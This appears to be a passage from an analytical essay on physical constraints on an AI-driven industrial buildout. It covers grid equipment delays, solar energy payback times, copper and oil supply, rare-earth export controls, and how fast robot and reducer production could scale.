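Robots would make the most difference in equipment factories, though only after a lag. Utility Dive (2025) reports that GE Vernova has added hundreds of manufacturing workers and machines to raise its turbine output, so labour is one limit on production. Manufacturers also have reason to expand carefully, because a boom in gas turbines collapsed in the early 2000s and left them with idle factories. They can also profit from scarcity. According to dpa-AFX, GE Vernova's operating margin rose from 8.1%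 to 15.4% in a year, partly because prices were favourable and it accepted orders selectively. Cheap labour alone wouldn't persuade a manufacturer to end a shortage that it profits from, although new competitors might.

If capable AI and robots became abundant in the United States tomorrow, new transformer factories would still take one to two years to build and equip, so the equipment shortage would last at least that long. Transmission lines would take longer, because landowners, courts and local governments would still have to agree to them, and some places have already stopped construction of new data centres. Two to four years seems a reasonable guess for the delay before electricity supply could grow quickly. After that, the equipment shortage would be over, but each new line would still need its own approval, which would slow growth for as long as the expansion depended on long-distance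 transmission.

The first automated factories could avoid much of this delay by locating where power is already available, as the IEA advises data-centre developers to do. An aluminium smelter or robot plant can ship its products to distant customers, so it could be built beside a dam, a gas field or a large solar farm, in whichever country approved it soonest. Average American waiting times therefore overstate the delay for the first few gigawatts. They become more relevant once the best sites fill up, which would happen quickly if output doubled every year or two.

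## How fast energy systems can reproduce themselves

Once the best sites are full, energy supply has to expand as fast as the factories that depend on it. Building power plants, power lines and batteries also takes energy. A system's energy payback time is how long it takes to produce as much energy as was used to build it, and this limits how fast an economy can grow on that source of energy.

### Why payback time limits growth

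In the fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder gives the example of a solar panel that takes 100 megajoules (MJ) to build and produces 10 MJ a day, so its payback time is ten days. Suppose an economy has a thousand of these panels and uses all their output to make more. They produce 10,000 MJ a day, enough for 100 new panels, so the stock grows by a tenth each day. In general, a system with payback time T cannot grow faster than

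g = 1/T

even if labour, materials and factories are free. With a payback time of ten days, g is at most 0.1 a day and the stock takes at least 0.69 × 10 ≈ 7 days to double.

The panel's lifetime hardly affects this limit. A panel that lasts 25 years and generates the energy used to make it in one year will produce 25 times that energy over its life, but most of this output comes too late to help a fast-growing economy.

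A contributor to the forum discussion *Does a need for broad automation really place a speed limit on economic growth?* applies the same reasoning to present-day solar panels, writing that with a payback time of about a year, they could not support GDP growth above 100% a year. The limit is actually about 170%, because panels made in January can help make more panels in June.

The limit also assumes that solar panels supply all the energy and that the energy needed per unit of output stays constant. While solar is still a small share of the energy supply, coal and gas can provide the energy to make panels, so the number of panels can grow faster than 1/T.

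### Growth without fossil fuels

Steelworks contain steel and machine tools are made with machine tools, so every industry has a payback time in its own product, which is the time it takes to produce as much of that product as building the industry required. Binder calculates these times from the US input-output tables, including what each industry uses indirectly through its suppliers. He compares today's technology with an economy that runs on electricity from present-day solar farms.

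| Industry | Payback time today | Payback time with solar electricity | Growth limit with solar electricity, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oil and gas extraction | 41 days | 4 days | 89 |
| Electricity generation | 30 days | 1.6 years | 0.64 |
| Machine tools | 29 days | 29 days | 12.6 |
| Iron and steel | 18 days | 19 days | 19 |
| Computing | 10 days | 10 days | 36 |

The maximum continuous growth rate for today's whole economy is 1.15 per year, a doubling time of about 7 months. No single industry comes close to imposing that limit. Even oil and gas extraction, which has the longest payback time, would on its own allow a rate of 9 per year. The whole-economy maximum is lower because industries also need one another's products. With solar electricity, generation alone limits the rate to 0.64 per year, and the whole-economy maximum falls to 0.48, a doubling time of about 17 months.

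The payback time for electricity rises so much partly because factories today make most steel and cement by burning fuel, and in an electric economy power plants would have to supply that energy too. A solar farm also needs far more equipment per unit of electricity than a gas-fired plant.

Binder finds that free energy would raise the maximum growth rate from 1.15 to only about 1.5 a year, since machine tools, steel and other capital goods would still take time to reproduce. In all these results, the growth rate is roughly one divided by the sum of the payback times for fuel and electricity and the time the rest of the economy needs to reproduce itself. The rest of the economy needs about 0.67 years, the reciprocal of 1.5. Adding the payback times gives 0.86 years for today's technology and 2.25 years with solar, which correspond to growth rates of 1.16 and 0.45.

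By the same rule, an energy payback time of three months would allow growth of about 1.1 a year, nearly the fossil-fuel rate. Cutting it to ten days would raise growth to about 1.4, so most of the benefit comes from cutting the payback time to a few months.

The first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* gives separate estimates, based on costs from the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory. In each case, a single technology supplies all the electricity, and one unit of electricity replaces three units of fuel because motors waste less energy than engines. Total electricity demand rises by 42%.

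| Growth rate per year | Solar without storage | Wind | Nuclear | Solar with four-hour batteries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At 2023 costs | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.48 | 0.37 |
| At projected 2030 costs | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| At projected 2035 costs | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.49 |

The comparable rate with fossil fuels is 0.79, or 0.58 if oil and gas extraction needs five times as much capital. Solar without storage would leave factories without power at night, so its rate, though almost as high as that of fossil fuels, is less useful than the rates for solar with batteries and for nuclear. Those two rates support Binder's summary that an electrified economy at today's costs would take closer to two years than one to double.

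These figures cannot be compared directly with the fall from 1.15 to 0.48, because for that later calculation Binder first removes offices and other capital that exists only for human workers. This raises the fossil-fuel rate from 0.79 to 1.15, so comparing 1.15 with the earlier 0.45 would exaggerate the effect of electrification. Binder also does not specify the later calculation's solar costs or whether it includes batteries. Neither set of figures includes construction delays or consumption, so actual growth would be slower than both sets show.

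### Comparison with life-cycle studies

Life-cycle studies estimate payback times differently, by adding up the energy that goes into each part of a solar installation. Binder reports that payback times in these studies are around a year for current energy sources, including large silicon solar farms. His own estimate of 1.6 years is longer but of the same order of magnitude.

The comparison depends on how studies count a panel's output. Most life-cycle studies credit a panel with the fuel that a thermal power station would have burned to generate the same electricity. If the station turns a third of its fuel's energy into electricity, a payback time of six months under that convention becomes eighteen months if only the electricity counts. Binder prefers the second method, which makes sense for an economy that has stopped burning fuel.

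The agreement supports his result for existing solar farms. It says little about the much lighter system he goes on to propose.

### The minimum energy for making materials

Turning ore into metal takes a minimum amount of energy whatever the process, because the metal must be separated from the oxygen or other elements bound to it. This minimum, calculated from the Gibbs free energy of the materials, is about 6.6 MJ per kilogram for steel, compared with a standard estimate of 13 for present energy use. For aluminium, the minimum is about 29 MJ per kilogram and the estimate of present use is 76.

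Those estimates overstate the waste because they include the fuel used to generate electricity. According to Binder, the best iron and aluminium plants use only about twice the minimum energy, and decades of engineering have barely changed that. Recovering more heat usually requires more elaborate equipment, which takes energy to build.

The energy used to make some materials is further above the theoretical minimum, for reasons that are hard to remove. Copper's minimum is negative, because the sulphur in its ore releases energy when it reacts with oxygen. But miners have to process about 200 tonnes of rock for each tonne of copper, and crushing that rock takes far more energy than the chemical reactions. Titanium producers still use an old, energy-hungry process because every attempt to replace it has failed.

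Better processes might halve the energy needed to make bulk metals. Using less material could save much more, because the layers of a solar panel can differ in thickness by a factor of thousands, while the energy needed to make a kilogram of material varies far less.

### A solar system built to last one year

Binder proposes a solar power system, designed with help from Claude, in which every part is as light as possible for one year of service. He also considers nuclear power and fossil fuels, and thinks all three could in principle take only days or weeks to produce the energy used to build them. He chooses solar because fossil fuels are finite and polluting, and nuclear plants are large and slow to build.

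The panel is a plastic film less than a tenth of a millimetre thick. Machines would unroll it across the ground and fasten it with steel staples. The film contains two layers of perovskite, a type of crystal that absorbs light strongly. The layers form a tandem cell, in which one captures visible light and the other near-infrared.

At a sunny site, sunlight averages 200 watts per square metre over day and night. With 25% efficiency and a further 20% lost to dust, heat and wiring, the film produces

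200 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 40 watts per square metre

Making a square metre of the film alone takes 4.1 MJ, which the film generates in about 28 hours. A panel with the same output that needed a year to generate the energy used to make it would take about 300 times as much energy to make.

The rest of the system adds more. Copper cables and converters collect the power, and aluminium lines carry it to the factories. Binder proposes storing power for the night in iron-air batteries, which charge by turning iron oxide into iron and discharge as the iron rusts. They return only about 55% of the energy put into them but use very cheap materials.

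| Transmission distance | Payback without storage | Payback with storage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.7 days | 4.3 days |
| 100 km | 2.7 days | 4.8 days |
| 500 km | 6.7 days | 7.2 days |
| 1,000 km | 12.3 days | 10.4 days |
| 3,000 km | 43 days | 28 days |

Storage shortens the payback time over long distances because the line can carry a steady flow instead of the midday peak. At 1,000 km, cables, converters and lines account for nearly two-thirds of the energy needed to build the system with storage, so moving factories closer to the panels would help more than improving the panels. If making each material took only the thermodynamic minimum of energy, the payback time would fall from 10.4 days to 3.4.

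### Adding factories and delays

The ten-day figure leaves out the energy needed to build the factories. One of Binder's aluminium smelting cells takes 2.6 terajoules to build, and the metal it produces in a year takes 62 terajoules to make, so 16 days of output takes as much energy as the cell itself. If the cell ran for decades, the energy used to build it would hardly matter. But in an economy growing at rate g, the average machine has been running for only 1/g, so the energy used to build it is spread over much less output.

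After estimating this effect for 36 production steps, Binder obtains

154g² + 10.4g = 1

where g is the growth rate per day. The second term covers the energy used directly, and the first adds the factories. The solution is 0.054 a day, which doubles the system in 13 days. Construction and supply delays lengthen that to 16 days with storage. Without storage, the doubling time at 1,000 km is 23 days.

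Binder assumes very short delays, with most factories taking two or three weeks to build and materials passing through the supply chain almost without waiting. Even with up to twelve days of transport and waiting added at every link, doubling times are still about a month or less. In a separate test, he gives the factories as much equipment as today's factories have and finds a doubling time of 32 days without delays.

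Growth could still be fast with a much slower supply chain. If energy had to be committed an average of six months before the new capacity first produced power, the earlier equation for construction lags would give a growth rate of 4.2 a year with a ten-day payback time. The system would double every two months, not counting the factories. That is far slower than Binder's result, but still faster than the rest of the economy could grow on his figures.

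### What remains undemonstrated

Manufacturers do not yet make perovskite tandem cells on the scale the design requires. Laboratory cells with two perovskite layers have reached 28% efficiency, so a finished panel could plausibly reach 25%. But the film also has to survive a year of sun, rain and wind behind extremely thin moisture barriers. The battery catalyst has worked for only hundreds of hours, but this matters less because Binder estimates that simpler catalysts would reduce the battery's efficiency only from 55% to 50%.

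The estimates for the factories are less certain than those for the materials. Claude estimated the factories' weights and construction times, and nobody has built an industrial supply chain that works nearly this fast. The design also allows for decades of engineering advances. AI might achieve these sooner, but the first automated factories would have to use existing energy sources.

Even if the design took ten times as much energy to build as estimated, its payback time would be about 100 days. By the rough rule above, and allowing for yearly replacement of the panels, the whole economy could then grow at about 0.9 a year, nearly twice the rate with present solar technology. Energy payback therefore looks like a serious constraint on an early solar-powered buildout, but probably not a permanent one.

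### Land and scarce elements

Faster reproduction would bring the system to its maximum size sooner. Binder puts present world energy use at about 18 terawatts (TW). Solar panels producing 40 watts per square metre could supply that much if they covered 450,000 square kilometres, roughly the area of Sweden.

By his figures, covering all land with solar panels would yield about 6,000 TW. But storage and transmission losses increase the panel area needed by about half, which reduces the total to around 4,000 TW, and many places get less sunlight than he assumes. Panels on a tenth of the land, roughly the area now used for crops, would supply about 400 TW, which is 22 times present energy use, or four to five doublings.

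Some elements would run short earlier. The table compares known reserves, meaning deposits that miners could profitably extract today, with the tonnes of each element that a 1,000 TW system would need.

| Element | Needed for 1,000 TW (million tonnes) | Reserves (million tonnes) | System size at which reserves run out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caesium | 3.1 | at most 0.19 | about 60 TW |
| Iodine | 91 | 6.3 | about 70 TW |
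| Tin | 12.4 | 6.0 | about 480 TW |
| Nickel | 259 | 140 | about 540 TW |
| Copper | 884 | 980 | about 1,100 TW |

Reserves can grow, because higher prices make poorer deposits worth mining. Producers could extract iodine from seawater, and Binder thinks designs without caesium should be possible. He also expects copper to become a constraint only after panels cover most of the land. That seems too optimistic unless miners find much more copper, since the 1,500 million tonnes of resources he lists would run out at about 1,700 TW.

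The table counts each system only once, so it leaves out replacement parts. If the parts of a 1,000 TW system lasted a year and recyclers lost 5% of the copper each time, the system would need 44 million tonnes of new copper a year, nearly twice current mine production. Once growth slowed, it would make sense to return to durable panels.

Davidson and Hadshar's upper limit of 100 trillion robots, each drawing 100 watts, would require 10,000 TW. Covering every continent with Binder's panels would not supply that much, so an economy of that size would need other energy sources or panels at sea or in space.

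## Minerals, metals and oil

Automated factories would need copper, steel and fuel long before solar panels covered a tenth of the land. The limited amount of a material can cap growth, the increasing equipment needed to extract each extra tonne can slow it, and the time it takes mines and wells to expand output can delay it. Delay looks like the biggest problem for most metals, while the amount available matters more for oil.

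### How much copper exists

Reserves are the deposits that miners could profitably extract today. Resources also include deposits that are too poor or too remote to mine profitably today, and some estimates add deposits that geologists expect to exist but have not yet found. The US Geological Survey, or USGS (2026), calls reserves a "working inventory". It puts copper reserves at 980 million tonnes, more than 3.5 times the 1970 estimate, even though miners have since extracted much more copper than was estimated in 1970.

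In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder gives copper a reserve life of 43 years, which is reserves divided by yearly mine output of about 23 million tonnes. Reserves keep growing, so this figure doesn't predict when copper will run out, but rapid industrial growth would use them up much faster. By his figures, people have ever mined about 800 million tonnes of copper, and nearly all of it is still in use in buildings, power lines and machines, so recycling can't supply much of the copper for new factories.

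If copper use stayed in proportion to output, an economy twice today's size would need another 800 million tonnes, which reserves would just cover. An economy five times today's size would need another 3,200 million tonnes beyond what people have already mined, but identified resources are only about 2,100 million. One ten times today's size would need another 7,200 million, more than Binder's estimate of 5,000–6,000 million for all resources, including undiscovered ones. On these assumptions, copper would limit the economy to seven or eight times its present size, or about three doublings.

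The real limit is probably much higher, because a buildout wouldn't need to copy household wiring and aluminium can replace copper in most electrical uses. An aluminium cable needs about 1.6 times the cross-section to carry the same current, but it weighs half as much. Most overhead transmission lines are already aluminium. Motors and transformers wound with aluminium are about 1.3 times larger and heavier, which most industrial users could accept.

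Aluminium makes up about 8% of the Earth's crust, so its supply is limited mainly by the electricity needed for smelting, roughly 15 megawatt-hours per tonne. Replacing all the copper now mined in a year with half its weight in aluminium would take about 170 TWh for smelting, or 0.6% of world electricity consumption. Iron is also plentiful, and its supply matters more than copper's because steel is the main material in a fast-growing economy.

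### What poorer ore costs

Miners generally extract the richest accessible ore first. The average copper content of mined copper ore has fallen from about 2% in 1900 to 0.5%. *Acid test* (2026), a Mining.com article about the IEA's latest copper forecast, reports a 40% fall since 1991.

A mine crushes the rock and separates out a concentrate that is about 30% copper, which a smelter then turns into metal. The smelter's costs don't depend on the ore's grade (the share of it that is copper), because the concentrate is the same whatever ore it came from. But if the grade halves, the mine has to dig and crush twice as much rock for each tonne of copper, so the mine's costs per tonne rise roughly in inverse proportion to the grade. Binder uses this rule to estimate how much more equipment copper mines would need as the economy grew.

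| Size of economy | Grade of the poorest ore in use | Ore per tonne of copper | Mining capital per tonne of copper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 0.49% | 204 tonnes | 1.0 |
| 2 times | 0.37% | 270 tonnes | 1.3 |
| 5 times | 0.25% | 400 tonnes | 2.0 |
| 10 times | 0.15% | 667 tonnes | 3.3 |

The rule is approximate. A study of 34 metals found that energy use, including smelting, rises more slowly than the rule implies. Using that study's results, the last figure in the table would be 2.0 instead of 3.3. Another study found a steeper rise for mining alone, because miners have to grind poor ore more finely to free the copper. The last two rows are also extrapolations. The survey of deposits that Binder cites covers 1,778 million tonnes of mineable copper, which is enough for the economy to double but not to grow fivefold.

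The cost of extracting scarce metals may jump once ore grades fall far enough. In 1976 the geologist Brian Skinner argued that metals such as copper, nickel and zinc occur in two forms with little in between. In ore, the metal forms separate mineral grains that a mill can sort from crushed rock. In ordinary rock, single atoms of the metal sit inside the crystals of other minerals. Extracting them means breaking down the whole rock chemically, which takes an estimated 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. Iron and aluminium do not have this "mineralogical barrier", but for copper it probably lies at a grade of around 0.1%. Conventional mills stop being practical at about 0.2%, so an economy ten times as large would have difficulty even before it reached the barrier.

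### How much higher costs would slow growth

Binder tests the effect of poorer deposits by multiplying the capital that extraction industries need and recalculating the maximum growth rate. With no increase in capital needs, the rate is 0.79 a year at emergency utilisation, before accounting for construction lags and consumption.

| Industry with higher capital needs | 2 times | 5 times | 10 times | 20 times |
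|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oil and gas | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.41 | 0.23 |
| Coal | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| Copper, nickel, lead and zinc | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Iron, gold, silver and other ores | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.64 |
| Other minerals, such as stone | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| All of these | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.17 |

Oil and gas extraction affects growth the most because it uses far more capital than any other kind of extraction. Doubling its capital needs lowers growth by about 0.06 a year, nearly thirty times as much as doubling those of copper, nickel, lead and zinc mines. Binder finds that realistic increases in capital needs across all metal mining would lower the growth rate by only about 0.02, and he considers even that an overestimate because manufacturers would switch materials.

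That seems right as long as miners can still find ore. The calculation treats scarcity only as a higher cost, so it can't represent metals that are unavailable at any reasonable price or that mines can't produce fast enough.

### Why oil would run short

Unlike most metals, which stay in use, most oil is burned, so Binder estimates how much oil went into building the world's present capital, for example as fuel for excavators, ships and cement works. Investment has made up about a quarter of world output, and the industries that supply it use 1.5 to 2 times as much energy per dollar as the average. He therefore attributes roughly a third of all past oil consumption, or 500 billion barrels, to the capital that exists today.

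About 1,500 billion recoverable barrels remain. Making the economy four times as large would mean building the present capital stock three more times, and

3 × 500 billion = 1,500 billion barrels

so a fourfold economy would largely exhaust the oil. Even this is optimistic, because people would go on burning oil for transport and heating during the buildout. Including those uses, Binder estimates that a single doubling would take 700–1,000 billion barrels. He concludes in an appendix that oil can't support much more than a doubling, whereas his main text gives the fourfold figure.

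The rate of oil production would limit the buildout long before the oil ran out. The world produces about 100 million barrels a day, or 37 billion a year. A doubling that needs 700–1,000 billion barrels would take 19 to 27 years of production at the present rate. Binder estimates that costs rise more steeply once output passes 110 million barrels a day, a tenth above today's level, because producers would have to turn to sources such as oil sands and the Arctic. Middle Eastern onshore fields break even at about $27 a barrel, oil sands at $65 and Arctic fields at $90.

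Other fuels are less scarce. People have used about 16% of the world's recoverable natural gas, compared with half of its oil, and Binder expects gas to become a serious constraint only in an economy eight to ten times as large. Coal would last much longer, but burning it on that scale would be catastrophic for the climate. Oil depletion would therefore slow growth rather than cap the size of the economy. It would force a switch to gas and then to electricity, and growth would fall towards the lower rates Binder calculates for solar and nuclear power.

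### How fast mines can expand

Doubling the copper in use within two years would take 400 million tonnes a year, about 17 times what mines now produce. Adding only half of the existing stock in that time would still take nearly nine times current mine production.

Existing mines can't provide much of the extra supply. Many factories could run for far more hours, but US mining already operates at about 85% of capacity in the data Binder uses, so it could increase output by less than a fifth. *Acid test* reports that the capital cost of adding capacity at existing mines has risen by 65% since 2020, to about the level for a new mine.

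A new copper mine takes around 17 years from discovery to production, according to the same article. During that time a company has to drill the deposit to measure it, design the mine, get permits, raise money and build the mine. Rare-earth mines take less time, about eight years on average, according to the IEA's *With new export controls on critical minerals, supply concentration risks become reality* (2025).

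A rushed buildout could skip much of the exploration at first, because known reserves hold enough copper for one doubling. Later doublings would depend on new discoveries, but only 5% of the copper deposits found in the past 35 years were found in the last decade. AI could help by choosing better drilling sites and interpreting the results, and robots could drill many holes at once. Exploration would still involve some waiting, because geologists use the results of each round of drilling to decide where to drill next.

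Automation should shorten mine design and construction more than the other stages. Much of a mine is earthworks, roads and processing plants, which robots could build around the clock. But if design and construction took six of the 17 years, for example, and automation cut them to two, the mine would still take 13 years unless the other stages also sped up.

Permits depend on governments and courts. Peru revoked the permit for the Tia Maria copper project in April 2026 and restored it 11 days later. The IEA leaves the Resolution project in the United States out of its supply forecasts because of ongoing lawsuits.

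Finance is slow mainly because investors fear that prices will fall before a mine opens. Lithium companies cut investment by around 40% in 2025 after two years of weak prices, yet lithium prices more than doubled between January 2025 and April 2026. AI wouldn't remove this fear, but a sustained boom might. The money shouldn't be hard to find. The IEA estimates that copper mining and refining need about $310 billion of investment through 2040, less than a tenth of the investment it expects in data centres by 2030.

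The IEA's *Global Critical Minerals Outlook 2026* (2026) reports that demand for lithium has grown by around 25% a year over the past two years, while demand for base metals has grown by about 1%. Lithium suppliers have evidently expanded quickly, though from a tiny base. If copper mining could also grow by 25% a year, output would reach nine times its present level in about ten years and 17 times in 13.

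The IEA expects copper mines that are operating or planned to fall about 25% short of what the world will need from them in 2035, even though it forecasts demand growing by only around 7 million tonnes by 2040, much less than in an industrial explosion. Higher prices would close some of that gap by encouraging more mining and substitution, but the shortfall shows that the industry is far from preparing for growth on that scale.

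Binder's model of the transition includes mining, but with construction lags of at most a year. Three to five years seems a more reasonable guess for known deposits, assuming automated construction and a government that wants the mine. If lags are that long, metal supply could delay the first doubling by several years, unless manufacturers quickly switched to aluminium or companies opened many mines before full automation arrived.

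### Rare earths and gallium

Some minerals are a risk because one country refines nearly all of them. Rare earths are 17 chemically similar elements that are fairly common in the Earth's crust but hard to separate. Four of them, neodymium, praseodymium, dysprosium and terbium, go into the strong permanent magnets used in car motors, wind turbines and many robots. In 2024 China mined 60% of these four elements, refined 91% and made 94% of the magnets, according to the IEA. Its share of magnet production was about 50% in 2005.

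Dysprosium, which helps magnets withstand heat, is the hardest of the four to produce more of. It comes mainly from clays in southern China and Myanmar, and miners can't extract it on its own, so getting more means processing 50 to 100 times its weight in other rare earths, most of which nobody would need. Binder estimates that the capital needed per tonne would rise fourfold if the economy were five times as large, and sevenfold if it were ten times as large. Motors can use ordinary ferrite magnets instead, but these store only about a tenth as much magnetic energy for their size.

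Gallium, which chipmakers use in power and radio electronics, is mainly a by-product of aluminium and zinc production. A higher gallium price does little to raise output because it wouldn't justify opening an aluminium plant. But a broad buildout would expand aluminium production, so gallium supply could grow with it. China produced 99% of the world's gallium in 2024, according to USGS figures in Tom's Hardware's *China suspends ban on rare earth exports to the U.S* (2025).

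### What export controls did

China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States in December 2024. In April 2025 it began requiring licences to export seven rare earths and the magnets that contain them. Magnet exports fell to 2,627 tonnes that month, 45% less than a year earlier (SMM, *Rare earth permanent magnets exports in April 2025 hit a record low*, 2025). In May they fell to 1,238 tonnes, 74% less than a year earlier (Trivium China, *Export controls drive China's REE magnet exports to five-year low*, 2025). Some carmakers in Europe and the United States temporarily reduced production or closed factories.

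The shortage didn't last, because China granted licences and exports recovered. China exported about 57,000 tonnes of magnets in 2025, only slightly less than the 58,000 tonnes it exported in 2024. Prices have taken longer to settle. According to the IEA, gallium, dysprosium and terbium cost about five times as much in Europe as in China in 2026, and germanium almost three times as much.

In October 2025 China announced much broader rules, which would have required licences even for some foreign products containing small amounts of Chinese rare earths. It suspended these rules and the ban on gallium exports a month later, after a meeting between Presidents Trump and Xi. The suspension of the October rules now expires on 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). The suspension of the gallium ban runs until 27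 January, according to VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026), and exporters still need licences.

The IEA estimates that the October rules, fully enforced, would put $6.5 trillion a year of production outside China at risk. This figure counts the full value of products that contain the magnets and assumes that China refuses the licences, so it is closer to an upper limit than a forecast of direct losses. Rare earths are a clear example of a weak link because a carmaker can't sell a car without the motors that use them, even though they account for less than 1% of the car's value and tripling their price would raise its cost by only 0.1%.

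### Building supply outside China

The IEA estimates that meeting the demand for magnet rare earths outside China would take around $60 billion of investment over ten years. A long disruption would cost far more. New refineries in the United States and higher output in Malaysia reduced the leading supplier's share of rare-earth refining to 85% in 2025. The IEA's *Supply concentration, export restrictions and declining investment* (2026) projects that this share will fall to 70% by 2035 if planned projects open on time.

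Equipment and know-how are harder to obtain than money. Only one company outside China sells the machines for one important step in making heat-resistant magnets, reportedly at more than ten times the Chinese price. Capable AI could help engineers work out processes that Chinese firms have refined over decades, and robots would relieve shortages of skilled workers. New refineries would still need specialised machinery, which can take several years to arrive.

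Manufacturers can also use less of a scarce material. After China restricted rare-earth exports in 2010, Japan's government and industry worked together to reduce demand, which fell to 30% below its 2010 level. Stockpiles can cover a temporary shortage, and the IEA puts the net cost of storing a year's imports of magnet rare earths at around $200 million for all countries outside China. Stockpiles would have to grow with the economy, because one that covers a year today would last only three months once consumption had doubled twice.

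Other countries could use the same leverage. The Democratic Republic of the Congo introduced an export quota on cobalt, and its price rose by around 130% between January 2025 and April 2026. A shortage of even a cheap chemical can threaten metal supply. More than 15% of new copper comes from mines that use sulphuric acid to dissolve the metal out of ore. The acid became scarce in 2026 after the closure of the Strait of Hormuz cut sulphur shipments and China stopped exporting acid. *Acid test* reports that some producers had only 30 to 60 days of supplies left.

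Export controls on rare earths and gallium would delay a buildout in the United States or Europe but wouldn't have the same effect in China, which would keep its own supply. They therefore affect where fast growth could start more than whether it could start.

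## Robots, chips and parts with few makers

A shortage of a part that only a few companies in the world can make slows the buildout in every country, unlike an export ban on a mineral. Examples include the precision gears that robots need and the advanced chips that run the AI directing them.

### How many robots factories make now

Denain and Rivière (2026) ask how quickly manufacturers could expand production if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work. Their study for the research institute Epoch AI, *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, starts from estimates of output in 2025.

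| Type of robot | Output in 2025 | Doubling time, 2022–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots (quadrupeds) | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 8 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |

The humanoid trend is the fastest and the least reliable. If it continued, manufacturers would make about 75 million humanoids in 2031. But doubling is easy when output is tiny, and today's humanoids can do so little useful work that most buyers want them for research or publicity. The quadruped trend is a better guide because customers already use quadrupeds for inspection and security.

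### Production after a sudden rise in demand

Denain and Rivière look at cases where war abruptly raised demand for complicated goods. The table shows how many times larger output became each year, before and after the shock.

| Case | Before | After | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 1.7 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 1.4 |
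| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | 1.0 | 4.65 | 4.7 |
| Small attack drones, war in Ukraine | 1.11 | 1.32 | 1.2 |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | 1.0 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

They consider ratios of 1.4 to 2.2 the most comparable and apply them to robots. Output of four-legged robots now grows about 2.3-fold a year. Multiplying that by the ratios gives growth of 3.2-fold to 5.1-fold a year after a shock, or a doubling roughly every five to seven months. Output of arms, drones and wheeled robots would double every 10–16 months. Humanoid output might be 200,000 a year at the end of 2027. If demand jumped then, three years of accelerated growth would raise output to 10–30 million a year.

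This range leaves out both the highest ratio and the lowest, and the lowest comes from drones, which are robots. The method also multiplies an industry's existing trend, so the humanoid figure is as doubtful as the humanoid trend. Wartime governments could order car factories to make tanks, but no one could give such orders in a commercial boom. However, robots that replaced manual workers would be worth far more than any product in the table.

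### Building the robot factories

New robots need new factories. Denain and Rivière estimate that building one takes at least 6–9 months in China, where 10–12 months is more usual, and at least two years in most Western countries. Converting a car plant can cut the Western time to 6–10 months. Their minimum for China seems a little short, because it relies mainly on Tesla's Shanghai car plant, which had reached only trial production after eight months.

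To estimate the space required, they use a plant called RoboFab, which belongs to the American company Agility. It covers 70,000 square feet and has a target of 10,000 humanoids a year. Assuming that it reaches 60% of the target, it would make

6,000 ÷ 70,000 ≈ 0.09 humanoids per square foot a year

which is close to the figure for car plants. Ten million humanoids a year would then take about 110 million square feet, which Denain and Rivière equate with 20 plants on the scale of Tesla's in Texas. They expect 40,000 people to build these plants and 40,000 to 120,000 to run them.

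The estimate of the workers needed to run the new plants looks low. RoboFab plans to employ 500 people, and at the same ratio of staff to floor space the new plants would need almost 800,000. Larger plants should need fewer people per robot, but probably not few enough to match the estimate. RoboFab now makes only 150–500 humanoids a year, so it has yet to reach the density it hopes for. Even so, 800,000 workers would be a small part of the world's manufacturing workforce.

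### The reducer limit

Electric motors spin fast but with little turning force, or torque. A reducer is a compact set of gears between a motor and a joint that trades speed for torque. With a ratio of 100 to 1, a motor spinning 3,000 times a minute turns the joint 30 times a minute, with almost 100 times the torque. This lets a small motor lift a heavy leg. A humanoid typically has 20 to 40 reducers.

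Manufacturers make about 3 million planetary reducers a year, the type that suits heavily loaded joints such as the hips. Denain and Rivière's reference humanoid uses six, so the limit is

3,000,000 ÷ 6 = 500,000 humanoids a year

or about 30 times the output of 2025. Cycloidal reducers, common in elbows, give the same limit, because factories make 2 million and each humanoid uses four. The supply of strain wave gears, which fit into wrists and fingers, would be enough for a million. These limits assume that humanoids get every reducer in the world, leaving none for quadrupeds or industrial arms.

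Most other parts are plentiful. Factories make 7 billion cameras a year, and a million humanoids would use less than 0.1% of them. But current output of torque sensors, and of the encoders that measure a joint's position, would be enough for only 1.25 million humanoids, and output of planetary roller screws would be enough for only 1.5 million. Making ten million humanoids a year would take 20 times as many planetary reducers as are made now and eight times as many torque sensors. Public data on these parts are poor, so actual output may be higher.

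Reducer makers should be able to expand fairly quickly. They work to tolerances of micrometres, not the nanometres of chipmaking, and they don't need clean rooms. Chinese suppliers close to the robot assemblers are investing heavily and accepting lower profits. Denain and Rivière expect output to at least double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030. If demand surges, they think output could grow 10–30 times, enough for 5–15 million humanoids a year.

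More dexterous robots would lower these numbers. The current Tesla Optimus has about 50 actuators (powered joints) in each hand, and if other makers copied it, each robot could need at least three times as many reducers. But simple grippers are often enough for warehouses and light manufacturing, so the first large markets may not require such hands.

### How many robots by 2030

Denain and Rivière consider both factories and parts to estimate how many robots a year the world could be making by the end of 2030 if demand jumped at the end of 2027.

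| Type of robot | Clearly achievable | Plausible | Very difficult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 1.5–3 million | 5–10 million | More than 15 million |
| Quadrupeds | 2–5 million | 8–15 million, possibly 20 million | Not given |
| Drones | 100–200 million | 300–500 million | 1 billion |

The humanoid figures are lower than the 10–30 million from the wartime comparison because manufacturers would spend much of 2028 building capacity. The estimates are also low because Denain and Rivière assume that ordinary human engineers, managers and workers run the expansion and that robots do not help to build robots. Superhuman management could matter from the start, but robot labour would make little difference until factories had produced a few million robots.

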